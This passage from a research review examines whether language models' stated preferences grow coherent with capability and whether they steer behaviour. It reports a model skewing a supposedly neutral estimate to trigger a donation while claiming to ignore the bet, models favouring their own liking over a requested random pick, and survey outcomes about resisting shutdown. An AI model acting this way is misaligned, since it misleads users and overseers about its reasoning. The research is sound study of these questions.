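Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that overlapping pretraining data makes models' utilities converge. Larger models may just be reproducing common human valuations more accurately. If so, rankings from different developers' models should be most similar where human writers agree, and should become more like people's as the models improve. The models' answers would also become more consistent, because a model that has learned a common ranking well will make few mistakes in reproducing it.

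The similarity between models fits this explanation. On 150 proposals for US policy, Mazeika and colleagues found that current models from several developers clustered closely. But agreement between models doesn't mean they describe people accurately. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compares models' answers for different countries with human data on six cultural dimensions. The models' answers for all countries were close together and near the middle on almost every dimension, and they differed markedly from the human data.

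In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five leading models answer 180 opinion questions from the point of view of people in 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt optimised for the task reduced this ratio to 1.94. Models may therefore be converging on an average impression from their training text rather than on what people in any country say they value.

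This explanation competes with consolidation if the survey only measures knowledge of other people. It would be a form of consolidation if pretraining grouped many separate valuations under one concept, such as human welfare, and the model's own choices came to follow that concept. Researchers could ask models what they would prefer and what most people would prefer, then see whether the two rankings diverge. Outcomes about the model itself would be especially useful for this comparison. In one outcome from the survey, the model stops an attempt to shut it down, and human writing contains no common valuation of that for the model to report.

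### A steadier assistant character

A model that has learned its assistant character poorly in post-training might answer one question as a cautious adviser and the next as a character from a film. Its combined answers could then contain preference cycles even if each character ranked the options consistently. With more thorough post-training, the model would answer as the same character every time.

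Ranking models by exam score doesn't separate the effects of size from those of training, because newer model families often differ from older ones in both pretraining and post-training. When Mazeika and colleagues ordered models by MMLU score, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 ranked above the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. If the newer model is also more coherent, size can't explain the difference.

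A single model can have different rankings for different characters. The conference version of *Utility Engineering* reports the rankings of a model told to answer as various US politicians. The correlation between the rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, while the correlation between those for Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. The survey's usual result may therefore be the default assistant's ranking rather than one that governs everything the model does.

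A steadier character doesn't obviously explain a trend among models of different sizes that had the same post-training, but it could if larger models learn a character better from the same examples. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help show how much of the consistency comes from the character.

This explanation describes one form that consolidation could take. "Answer as the assistant would" is a broad preference that could cover coding, medicine and leases. But it could also be tied to ordinary chats, a very common context, and lose its influence when the model plays another character or works on a long task.

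### A format that requires a choice

Models must answer the survey with only "A" or "B", so they can't say that two outcomes are equal, that the answer depends on something else, or that they can't compare them. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) describes separating strict preference, indifference and indecision as a challenging task even with people. Its experiment included forced and free choices, and let people select more than one option.

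Scoring can remove these differences too. In its replication of the utility survey, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each uninterpretable answer as half a vote for each option, so a refusal is scored the same as a tie. A small improvement to one option could help separate indifference from indecision. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should prefer $3,100 to the car, but if it can't compare them, the extra $100 may make no difference. Mazeika and colleagues' example raised the sum to $10,000, which is too large an increase to distinguish the two cases.

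The survey format doesn't let models rate two outcomes as equal, so the trend could arise because more capable models break ties more consistently. A simple rule, such as picking whichever outcome sounds more positive, would produce high confidence and no cycles even among outcomes the model would otherwise rate as equal. This explanation competes with consolidation because it treats much of the ranking as a product of the survey. But it can't explain choices between outcomes whose values clearly differ, such as a fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact.

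When models have other options, they use them often. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. They then checked how well each model's ranking of values matched its choices in written dilemmas, and whether the match improved with capability. For the 16 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the outcome depended on where neutral answers were available:

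| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between capability and the match | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| When comparing values | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| When comparing values and in dilemmas | −0.04 | 0.88 |

Changing the available answers made a trend with capability appear or disappear. Even the positive result is weak, since another measure of correlation on the same data gave 0.42 with a p-value of 0.11. Mahajan and colleagues also left neutral answers out of their rankings, so some rankings rested on few comparisons. Their results don't refute the trend in *Utility Engineering*, because they measured the match between two rankings rather than the coherence of one, but they show why researchers should test that trend with neutral answers allowed.

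Khan and colleagues tested the claim that GPT-4o values lives in different countries unequally. They used the same 11 countries as Mazeika and colleagues but asked the model to rate its preference on a scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues concluded that such answers are largely a product of how researchers ask the question.

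Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured something slightly different from Mazeika and colleagues' study. They averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices between different numbers of lives. A habit of favouring one country when two options are equal could produce the ranking on the four-point scale, but it wouldn't easily explain the fitted curves, which imply that a model would choose one Japanese life over five American ones. GPT-4o's neutral answers could mean that it is indifferent, or that post-training taught it to affirm equality whenever it can.

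### Wording and what the stated trade-offs mean

Olli Järviniemi, commenting on *Utility Engineering*, warned against reading too much into the claim that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. He wrote that, out of context, people might take this to mean that GPT-4o would give military advice that sacrificed almost 10 Americans to save one Japanese person, multiply the value of Japanese lives by 10 when comparing charities, or accept ten times as many deaths among American employees if it ran a company. *Utility Engineering* tested none of these, and Järviniemi thought its survey results were very little evidence about such decisions. He added that a person who rejected the whole question might still pick an option because they had to.

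Another commenter reran part of the study with the published code and suspected that GPT-4o-mini was choosing which news it would rather hear. It might choose news that it had received $30 over news that someone had survived a terminal illness because the $30 was more surprising, without taking the choice to mean that the person would die. The commenter rewrote each option to state what would happen to both groups of people, so that choosing one group clearly meant the other would die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions.

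Mantas Mazeika, the study's first author, replied that the researchers meant the options to be read as news, and that the questions about lives already implied a choice between the groups. He couldn't reproduce GPT-4o-mini's preference for the $30, and the commenter's reruns gave conflicting results. But he agreed that models don't have a single utility function, and said that when they reasoned before answering, they valued lives in different groups at ratios much closer to one to one. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the same question template both with and without reasoning.

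Khan and colleagues found that smaller changes matter too. Reversing the order of the answers on a scale, or asking for just a number instead of the full answer, often shifted models' ratings by more than the typical difference between countries. They also asked models to rate pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist versus collectivist. Asking models to give their reasons first changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, as did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach.

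These findings are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept similar rankings when the wording changed. A new wording that raises every rating by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, and one that halves every gap between utilities leaves the correlation between the old and new utilities at 1. Sensitivity to wording therefore casts more doubt on exact exchange rates than on the order of very different outcomes.

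### Do the gambles and probes rule these explanations out?

The best reply to the noise explanation is that *Utility Engineering* also reports results on gambles and probes. It might seem that fewer mistakes in answering the survey couldn't explain either set of results.

Yet less noise alone would reduce the error on gambles. Suppose a model values a fifty-fifty gamble at exactly the average utility of its two outcomes, and each estimated utility has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The gap between the gamble's estimated utility and the average of the other two then has a standard deviation of

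√(s² + s²/4 + s²/4) = 1.22s,

and its average size is 0.98s. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected-utility error falls from 0.49 to 0.10 even though the model treats gambles exactly as it did before.

However, a model that valued each gamble at its best possible prize would make large errors even if its answers were perfectly consistent. In the earlier example, it would give the gamble a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.1. A very small error is therefore evidence that a model takes the odds into account. The correlation with exam scores is much weaker evidence, because it would also appear if higher-scoring models were only less noisy. Researchers should compare each model's error with the amount its noise would produce, and look for a trend in the remaining error.

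Random answers could also explain why the probes' accuracy was near chance for the smallest models, since no probe can predict choices that are mostly random. Even a perfect probe's correlation with a noisy set of utilities can't exceed √ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeated estimates of those utilities. If ρ is 0.3, the limit is about 0.55. To find out whether small models lack the information or just answer erratically, researchers could train probes on a small model's activity to predict a larger model's utilities. If that worked, the small model would already contain the information.

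*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives stronger evidence that probes can find something that influences choice. In its experiment, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, chose which of two tasks to complete. A probe trained on 10,000 tasks predicted the model's utilities for topics left out of the probe's training with a correlation of 0.82. A small text-embedding model, which represents the meaning of a task's description, reached only 0.35. After a commenter called this comparison unfair, the researcher tried a larger embedding model, which came close to the 0.63 achieved with the pretrained version of Gemma. This means that much of the signal comes from what the tasks are about.

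The probe also tracked changes in preference. When instructions gave Gemma new likes and dislikes, its new utilities correlated with the old ones at 0.11, but the original probe's predictions correlated with the new utilities at 0.63. Adding the probe's direction to the network's activity for one task and subtracting it for the other changed the chance of choosing a task by about 17%, while random directions had almost no effect on average. Neither fewer slips nor a habit of picking one letter would explain this, because changing the internal activity changed the choice.

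However, the probe worked better for some characters than for others. Its correlation with Gemma's utilities was 0.73 when the model played an aesthete, 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist whose favourite tasks were harmful requests. Different characters seem to share part of the machinery for evaluating tasks, but not a single set of preferences. The probe method also worked on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but two models are too few to show whether this machinery becomes more unified as models become more capable.

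## Does the trend hold when the questions are varied?

The trend doesn't hold reliably. In *Incoherent Values?*, a June 2026 preprint, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar made survey outcomes gradually better and checked whether models became more likely to choose them. The largest of three related OpenAI models passed this test less often than the middle one. Reasoning before answering raised most models' scores. But the test has flaws that make it hard to compare models. A study of financial choices also suggests that a model can rank options consistently while responding to details that shouldn't matter.

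### How the ladder test works

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi and colleagues took this principle from the philosopher Caspar Hare and applied it to outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, changed one property of each outcome to write three worse and three better versions, which made a "ladder" of seven versions. One ladder, built around a person being happy for ten minutes, runs from faint contentment to the most intense happiness the person has ever felt.

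The researchers compared every version with the same 30 alternatives, asking each question 20 times, as Mazeika and colleagues did. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative gives a curve of seven win rates, one per version. A curve passes if it never falls as the outcome improves. A model's strict monotonicity is the share of its 3,000 curves (100 ladders times 30 alternatives) that pass.

A fall in the curve can reveal a preference cycle. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between saving one alligator from death and each level of a person's happiness on the ladder. It became less likely to choose the person's happiness when that happiness improved from mild to ordinary. Suppose it chose mild happiness over the alligator in 15 of 20 answers, but ordinary happiness in only 8. If it also prefers ordinary to mild happiness in a direct comparison, then it prefers mild happiness to the alligator,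 the alligator to ordinary happiness, and ordinary happiness to mild happiness.

Smaller falls don't produce a cycle. If the win rate drops from 19 to 17 answers out of 20, the model prefers happiness to the alligator both times. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that variable choices aren't irrational in themselves, and that researchers need a standard for how often a model must choose an option before they can say it prefers that option. Strict monotonicity has no such threshold, so a curve fails the test whether the win rate falls from 19 to 17 or from 15 to 8.

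### Results by model and subject

Models chose the better of two versions on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves passed. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. Its last two columns give the share of curves in which a statistical test detected a rise.

| Model | Curves that pass, no reasoning | Curves that pass, reasoning | Detectable rise, no reasoning | Detectable rise, reasoning |
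|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, strict monotonicity rises from Nano to Mini and then falls for the standard model, with or without reasoning. Two much smaller models, Ministral with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, scored 58.2% and 60.0% without reasoning, about the same as standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't seem to emerge from capability, but they acknowledge that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of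 larger ones. They also suggest that distillation itself may make a small model more coherent. Mini's lead over the standard model could therefore come from how OpenAI trained it.

A newer model can also look less consistent than an older one. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the intensity of trade-offs. GPT-4o's choices responded significantly to intensity in all six categories of trade-off, but its successor GPT-5's choices did so in only three (restricted capabilities, deletion and shutdown). This isn't clear evidence of incoherence, because a model that refuses a trade at every intensity would also show no response.

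Scores on the ladders also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models averaged 38% on personal freedom and 68% on life and species. With reasoning, they averaged 39% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues argue that general imprecision would have spread failures evenly across subjects, and that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. But only three ladders covered personal freedom and four covered life and species. Religion, which also had low scores, had only one ladder, so one badly worded version could lower every model's score for that subject.

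### Problems with the measure

The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% looks larger than it is, because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole curves. A curve has six steps, and one fall is enough to fail it. If each step held independently with probability p, then 59.5% of curves would pass when

p⁶ = 0.595, which gives p ≈ 0.92.

About 92% of steps would therefore hold. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 Nano's 25.3% corresponds to about 80% of steps holding, and Opus 4.6's 80.1% to about 96%. Models also made more mistakes within ladders than one would expect from the 97.3%, getting every comparison right, in both orders, on only 54% of ladders.

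Flat curves raise the opposite problem. If a model would rather save the alligator than produce any amount of happiness, its win rate is zero for all seven versions and the curve passes. The model may be coherent, but the curve is no evidence of that. This matters most for Opus 4.6, which had the highest score. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% had a detectable rise, so at least 22% passed without one. Without reasoning, at least 12% did. When Nano didn't reason, 86.1% of its curves had a rise, which gave it many more chances to fail than Opus had.

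The true share of flat or nearly flat curves may be higher, because the statistical test detects a rise too easily. It treats the 20 answers to a question as independent, but the researchers set the temperature to 0, so most were near-repeats.

The ladders themselves may also cause some failures. If an "improved" version also introduced another consideration, a model could choose it less often without contradicting itself. In one of three checks on 146 ladders, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine ladders clearly passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check, so at least 91 of the final 100 had not clearly passed this one.

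Finally, some falls are possible even with a single stable ranking. In the utility model from *Utility Engineering*, some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose saving the alligator has mean utility 0 and variance 0.1, mild happiness has mean 0.4 and the same variance, and ordinary happiness has mean 0.5 but variance 0.4. An AI that fits this model would choose mild happiness over the alligator 81% of the time and ordinary happiness over the alligator only 76% of the time, although ordinary happiness has the higher mean utility.

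Drops like this violate strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that prefers x to y and y to z should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations in every model and dataset it covers, and finds that no single ranking with the same kind of noise for every outcome can explain them. A single ranking could still explain them if the noise differs between outcomes. The paper instead proposes that models choose according to several rankings, which would fit a collection of separate preferences better than one broad preference.

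### Base models and post-training

The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score in the ladder study, 10.1%. In slides for *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi and colleagues call this strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters, and that post-training selects from them.

The base model's score isn't comparable with the others, because the researchers calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to each answer instead of counting written answers. At temperature 0, a chat model whose preference changes slightly usually still gives the same answer, so its win rate stays level and the curve passes. Exact probabilities almost never stay level, and a fall from 0.501 to 0.500 is enough to fail a curve. The base model's curves mostly went in the right direction, with 87.4% showing a detectable rise, the second-highest share among the 16 configurations.

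Even if base and post-trained models were scored in the same way, differences between them would be hard to interpret. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which compares the two as judges, notes that the base models it covers can't do the judging task at all. Any difference between the two versions therefore reflects both the ability to do the task and whatever post-training added. A base model might similarly do badly on a survey because it hasn't learned to answer surveys.

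Post-training can also change which preferences a model has. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to allow personal preferences, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms. This suggests that post-training doesn't simply bring out one set of preferences that all models acquire from similar text.

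### Consistent rankings, irrelevant details

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Each question gave the portfolios' expected returns and standard deviations, which measure how widely returns vary. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the strength of each preference directly from the network's output.

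The models handled the financial content well. All 12 always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk, and all were risk-averse. Preference cycles were rare for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was transitive in 86% of the relevant sets of three portfolios.

They did much worse when the researchers changed something irrelevant. Given two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between those two. If the odds change by a factor of r, the model's score on this test is

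2 / (1 + r).

A model whose odds stay the same scores 1, and one whose odds double scores 0.67. The lowest score, 0.122 for Gemma 4, corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds.

For two families, the study includes models of different sizes:

| Model | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Irrelevant third portfolio | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
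| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 |

In both families, the larger model ranked portfolios more consistently but scored worse on the two tests with irrelevant changes. However, the larger models were also more decisive, as measured in the last column by how much the log odds of choosing a portfolio rise when its expected return improves by one percentage point. If a model becomes twice as decisive about everything, an irrelevant detail will also shift its log odds twice as much. Buchanan and Foster saw a similar effect when they trained three copies of a model to have the same attitude to risk but different levels of decisiveness. As decisiveness rose from 1 to 4, the score with a third portfolio fell from 0.948 to 0.496.

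Dividing each shift in log odds by the model's decisiveness gives a rough correction. For Llama, the third portfolio then matters as much as 4.2 percentage points of return in the smaller model and 3.0 in the larger. For Qwen, the figures are 2.4 and 2.6. The apparent worsening with size therefore reverses for Llama and nearly disappears for Qwen.

Irrelevant details mainly change choices that are close. In the open models, the position of a portfolio decided none of the choices where one option was better in both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those where a model's fitted utilities were equal. Falls in the ladder curves may have a similar cause, since a small effect of wording or position is most likely to change a choice when an improved outcome is nearly tied with the alternative.

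Rewording the question changed some models' attitude to risk. With the original wording, the smaller Llama's fitted utilities predict that it would choose a portfolio with an 8% return and a 10% standard deviation over one with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation 54% of the time. With the same figures in a compact list, they predict that it would choose the riskier portfolio 52% of the time, so both preferences are weak. Risk aversion varied much less across wordings in the larger Llama than in the smaller one, but in the Qwen family it varied more in the larger model.

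Training can also reduce these failures without making a model larger. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama to have a chosen attitude to risk and penalised it for favouring a letter, which raised its score on identical portfolios from 0.84 to about 0.99. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using coherence tests as a reward in training. If developers do this, later models may score higher because they were trained to, so higher scores would be weaker evidence that preferences merge on their own.

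### Does reasoning make stated preferences more consistent?

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the standard model. Nano with reasoning scored higher than either larger model without it. Most of the evidence that reasoning helps comes from the GPT-5.4 family, because the gains were only 4 points for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell by 9 points.

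Some of the gain could come from flatter curves, since reasoning reduced the share of curves with a detectable rise in all six models. But flatter curves can't explain all of Nano's gain. With reasoning, 58.2% of its curves passed and 76.8% had a rise, so at least 35.0% both passed and had a rise. Without reasoning, no more than 25.3% passed, so no more than 25.3% could have done both. For the other models, the published figures aren't enough to determine whether flatter curves explain the whole gain.

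The GPT-5.4 models also had to fit their reasoning and answer into 150 or 200 tokens (pieces of text), while the other reasoning models had 3,000. Ajayi and colleagues excluded answers they couldn't read, so the results may leave out questions on which the GPT-5.4 models ran out of tokens.

In the portfolio study, position had a stronger effect when Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. For the smaller Llama, the advantage of being listed first rose from the equivalent of about 4.5 percentage points of return to about 14. The effect also grew for Ministral, Gemma 2 and Qwen, though Qwen switched to favouring the second option. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise a choice that position has already influenced.

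### What this means for the forecasts

The consolidation view predicts that larger models will probably be more consistent when questions change, but the GPT-5.4 results don't show this. With the probabilities from the earlier illustration, the rise from Nano to Mini and the fall from Mini to the standard model would together multiply the odds of consolidation by 0.64, which would take someone from even odds to a 39% chance. The real evidence is weaker than that because of the problems with the measure and the possible effect of distillation.

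The reinforcement view can accommodate these results more easily, partly because it allows consistency to rise or fall. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that each comparison may activate a different response depending on how the options are framed, which is close to what Turner and Pope would expect. But the ladders test only a small part of that view, because they change the intensity of an outcome while the context remains a survey.

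Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory fits the fall from Mini to standard GPT-5.4 but not the rise from Nano to Mini. The portfolio results also give it little support, because the larger models' greater sensitivity to irrelevant options mostly disappears after correcting for decisiveness.

The gains from reasoning in the GPT-5.4 family fit the consolidation view. The decline in GLM-4.5 Hybrid and the stronger effect of position in small models fit the reinforcement view better, although poor reasoning could explain both just as well.

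## Do more capable models act on consistent preferences?

Current studies don't show that more capable models act on consistent preferences. Models' stated preferences predict the advice they give and, in one experiment, how long they persist with a failing task, but seem to have little effect on how well the models work. These experiments also compare too few models to show whether stated preferences predict actions better in more capable models. Hägele and colleagues measured how consistency changes with model size and reasoning time, but they studied mistakes on tasks rather than preferences.

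### Preferred outcomes as prizes

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a June 2026 preprint, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' survey with seven models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, with 93.6% for the smallest model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and no more than 95.6% for any model. The test was fairly easy because the outcomes in three of the four subjects differed in how many lives they saved, so a ranking based mostly on lives saved would predict many of the answers.

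Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which the prize was a sponsor's funding for a particular outcome. For each comparison, the model wrote one piece for a prize from the top third of its ranking and another for a prize from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the prizes.

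Zhou and Ackerman made three further comparisons to check that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges would notice. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, won by the first version named.

| Versions compared | Win rate | 95% interval | Clear effects among 28 pairings of model and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize, less preferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 |
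| Appeal for maximum effort, no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 |
| Harmful prize, no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | Not given |

The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 comparisons between prizes, which left about 138 untied comparisons for each pairing of model and task. With a correction for testing 28 pairings, the preferred prize would have had to win about 64% of these to count as a clear effect. The average over all pairings is more informative because its interval rules out all but a small effect, much smaller than the effect of calling the model "world-class".

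Larger utility gaps between the two prizes didn't reliably increase the win rate either, except in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, where work for the preferred prize won 57.3% of the time. In *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the study, Ackerman attributed this result to the policy prizes. Models seemed to do worse work for policies they ranked low, rather than better work for policies they ranked high.

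### Did the models disbelieve the offer?

One commenter on the post suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and changed the models' work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point shows that the models noticed the prize, but not that they believed it was real. Post-training teaches models not to help with harmful requests, so a prize that funds bioweapons research might weaken their work even if they thought the competition was fictional. The written reasoning is better evidence, although it may leave out factors that influence a model's behavior.

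Another commenter asked whether the models were already doing their best. They were not on the writing tasks, because appeals for effort improved the results. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen these tasks for that reason. A similar appeal had not raised scores on GPQA, AIME 2024 or LiveCodeBench, which are difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming. Models apparently try as hard as they can on such tests whatever the prompt offers, so offering a prize could not raise their scores.

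Training could also explain the result on the writing tasks. Post-training rewards models for following instructions, and "Produce the strongest essay you are capable of" is an instruction, while a prize is not. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the essay topic or the project. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no prize. This counts against another possible explanation, that the less preferred prize worked as well as the preferred one because models put full effort into saving even one life.

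The reinforcement view easily explains these results. Post-training often rewards models for following instructions and refusing harmful requests, but rarely for writing a better essay because a charity will benefit. A preference that influences survey answers therefore needn't influence essays. A model with one broad preference for doing what the user asks would behave in much the same way, but then the survey's coherent ranking would not measure the preference that governs the model's work.

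Zhou and Ackerman concluded that a model's coherent survey answers about its preferences should not count as evidence that those preferences affect its behaviour elsewhere. Their experiment supports this for the quality of written work. It doesn't show whether capability changes the effect, because the seven models come from six developers and the researchers could not afford to test the latest frontier models.

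### Advice and performance

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' advice on donations closely matched their preferences. The researchers, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five unnamed frontier models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations, two at a time. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings from these two sets of answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 recipients, the amounts correlated with the models' preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

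These correlations are high partly because the two questions are similar. A model could answer both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" by judging which recipient is better, based on what it has read about each one's reputation. The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences.

The models also more often refused to give advice involving recipients they ranked low. The correlation between low ranking and refusal ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. Preferences may not cause these refusals, because post-training could make a model both rate a controversial organisation poorly and avoid discussing it.

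A harder test is whether a model's preferences affect its performance on an unrelated task. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no reading-comprehension questions from the BoolQ test and told them that correct answers would win the user money to donate to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

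The researchers found no difference between recipients on longer tasks that required tools, which came from GAIA, a test of general assistance, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. But they used only ten recipients per model and warned that they could have missed small effects.

Slama and colleagues suggested two explanations for the weak effects. Training to be helpful may push models to perform well whoever benefits, outweighing their preferences. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to direct a long piece of work. If the first explanation is right, preferences could resurface in models with less training in helpfulness, or in situations where it is unclear what would help. If the second is right, they would probably have limited influence there too, unless the associations deepen as models grow.

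### Persistence, estimates and random choices

There is some evidence that models' stated preferences can influence their effort. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models access to a Bitcoin wallet and told them to send a small sum to a named recipient. The transfer always failed, and the researchers counted how often each model tried before giving up. They also separately asked the models how much they would like each recipient to get a $10 donation.

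All three models tried harder for some recipients than for others. The correlation between attempts and stated liking was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers called the experiment exploratory. With about 15 recipients, the lowest correlation has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.8. The researchers left out refusals, but a model unsure whether it should send the money might still have given up sooner.

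Preferences also affected answers that were supposed to be neutral. In one example, Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that an answer below 40 million would send money to a good cause. The model first calculated 54 million. It then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet.

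In another test, models had to pick at random between two activities for a group of friends. They tended to pick the activity they had rated higher, with correlations from 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.82 for GPT-5.5. Giving the models a tool that flipped a coin was enough to eliminate this correlation. For most models, their own liking explained the picks better than their estimate of what would be good for the user, but for Opus 4.8 the reverse was true. Opus may have been trying to help the friends even though they had asked for a random choice.

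The results may differ from those of the writing competitions because the actions bring about the preferred outcome more directly. A completed transfer delivers the money, and an estimate below the threshold triggers the donation, but a better essay only improves the chance of winning. Or stronger models may act on their preferences more. Betley and colleagues tested more capable models than Zhou and Ackerman, but the two teams' tasks were too different for their results to separate these explanations.

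Survey preferences can also fail to predict choices that directly decide an outcome. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict what the models do in the final round of several games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions differed most consistently from the models' behavior in how much money the model itself earned. Their accuracy for the partner's earnings and the effect on the environment varied by game and model.

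### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues studied how consistently models act by analyzing their errors. They had models attempt each task at least 30 times and compared the results with a known target. Bias is the gap between that target and the model's average result, and error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

For programming tasks, the target was to pass every automatic test of the finished code. Suppose a model passes one such test with probability p. Its average result is p and the target is 1, so

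squared bias = (1 − p)²,
variance = p(1 − p),
total error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

For a single test, dividing the variance by the total error gives an error-incoherence of p, the pass rate. A model that passes 90% of the time scores 90%, and one that passes 10% of the time scores 10%, because its failures are more consistent. With several tests, error-incoherence is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails most often.

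A model's behaviour can also become less variable while its error-incoherence rises, because error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10. Error-incoherence then doubles from 25% to 50%, even though variance has halved.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The clearest pattern was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. This held for science questions, for programming tasks where the models took more actions, and for questions about AI safety.

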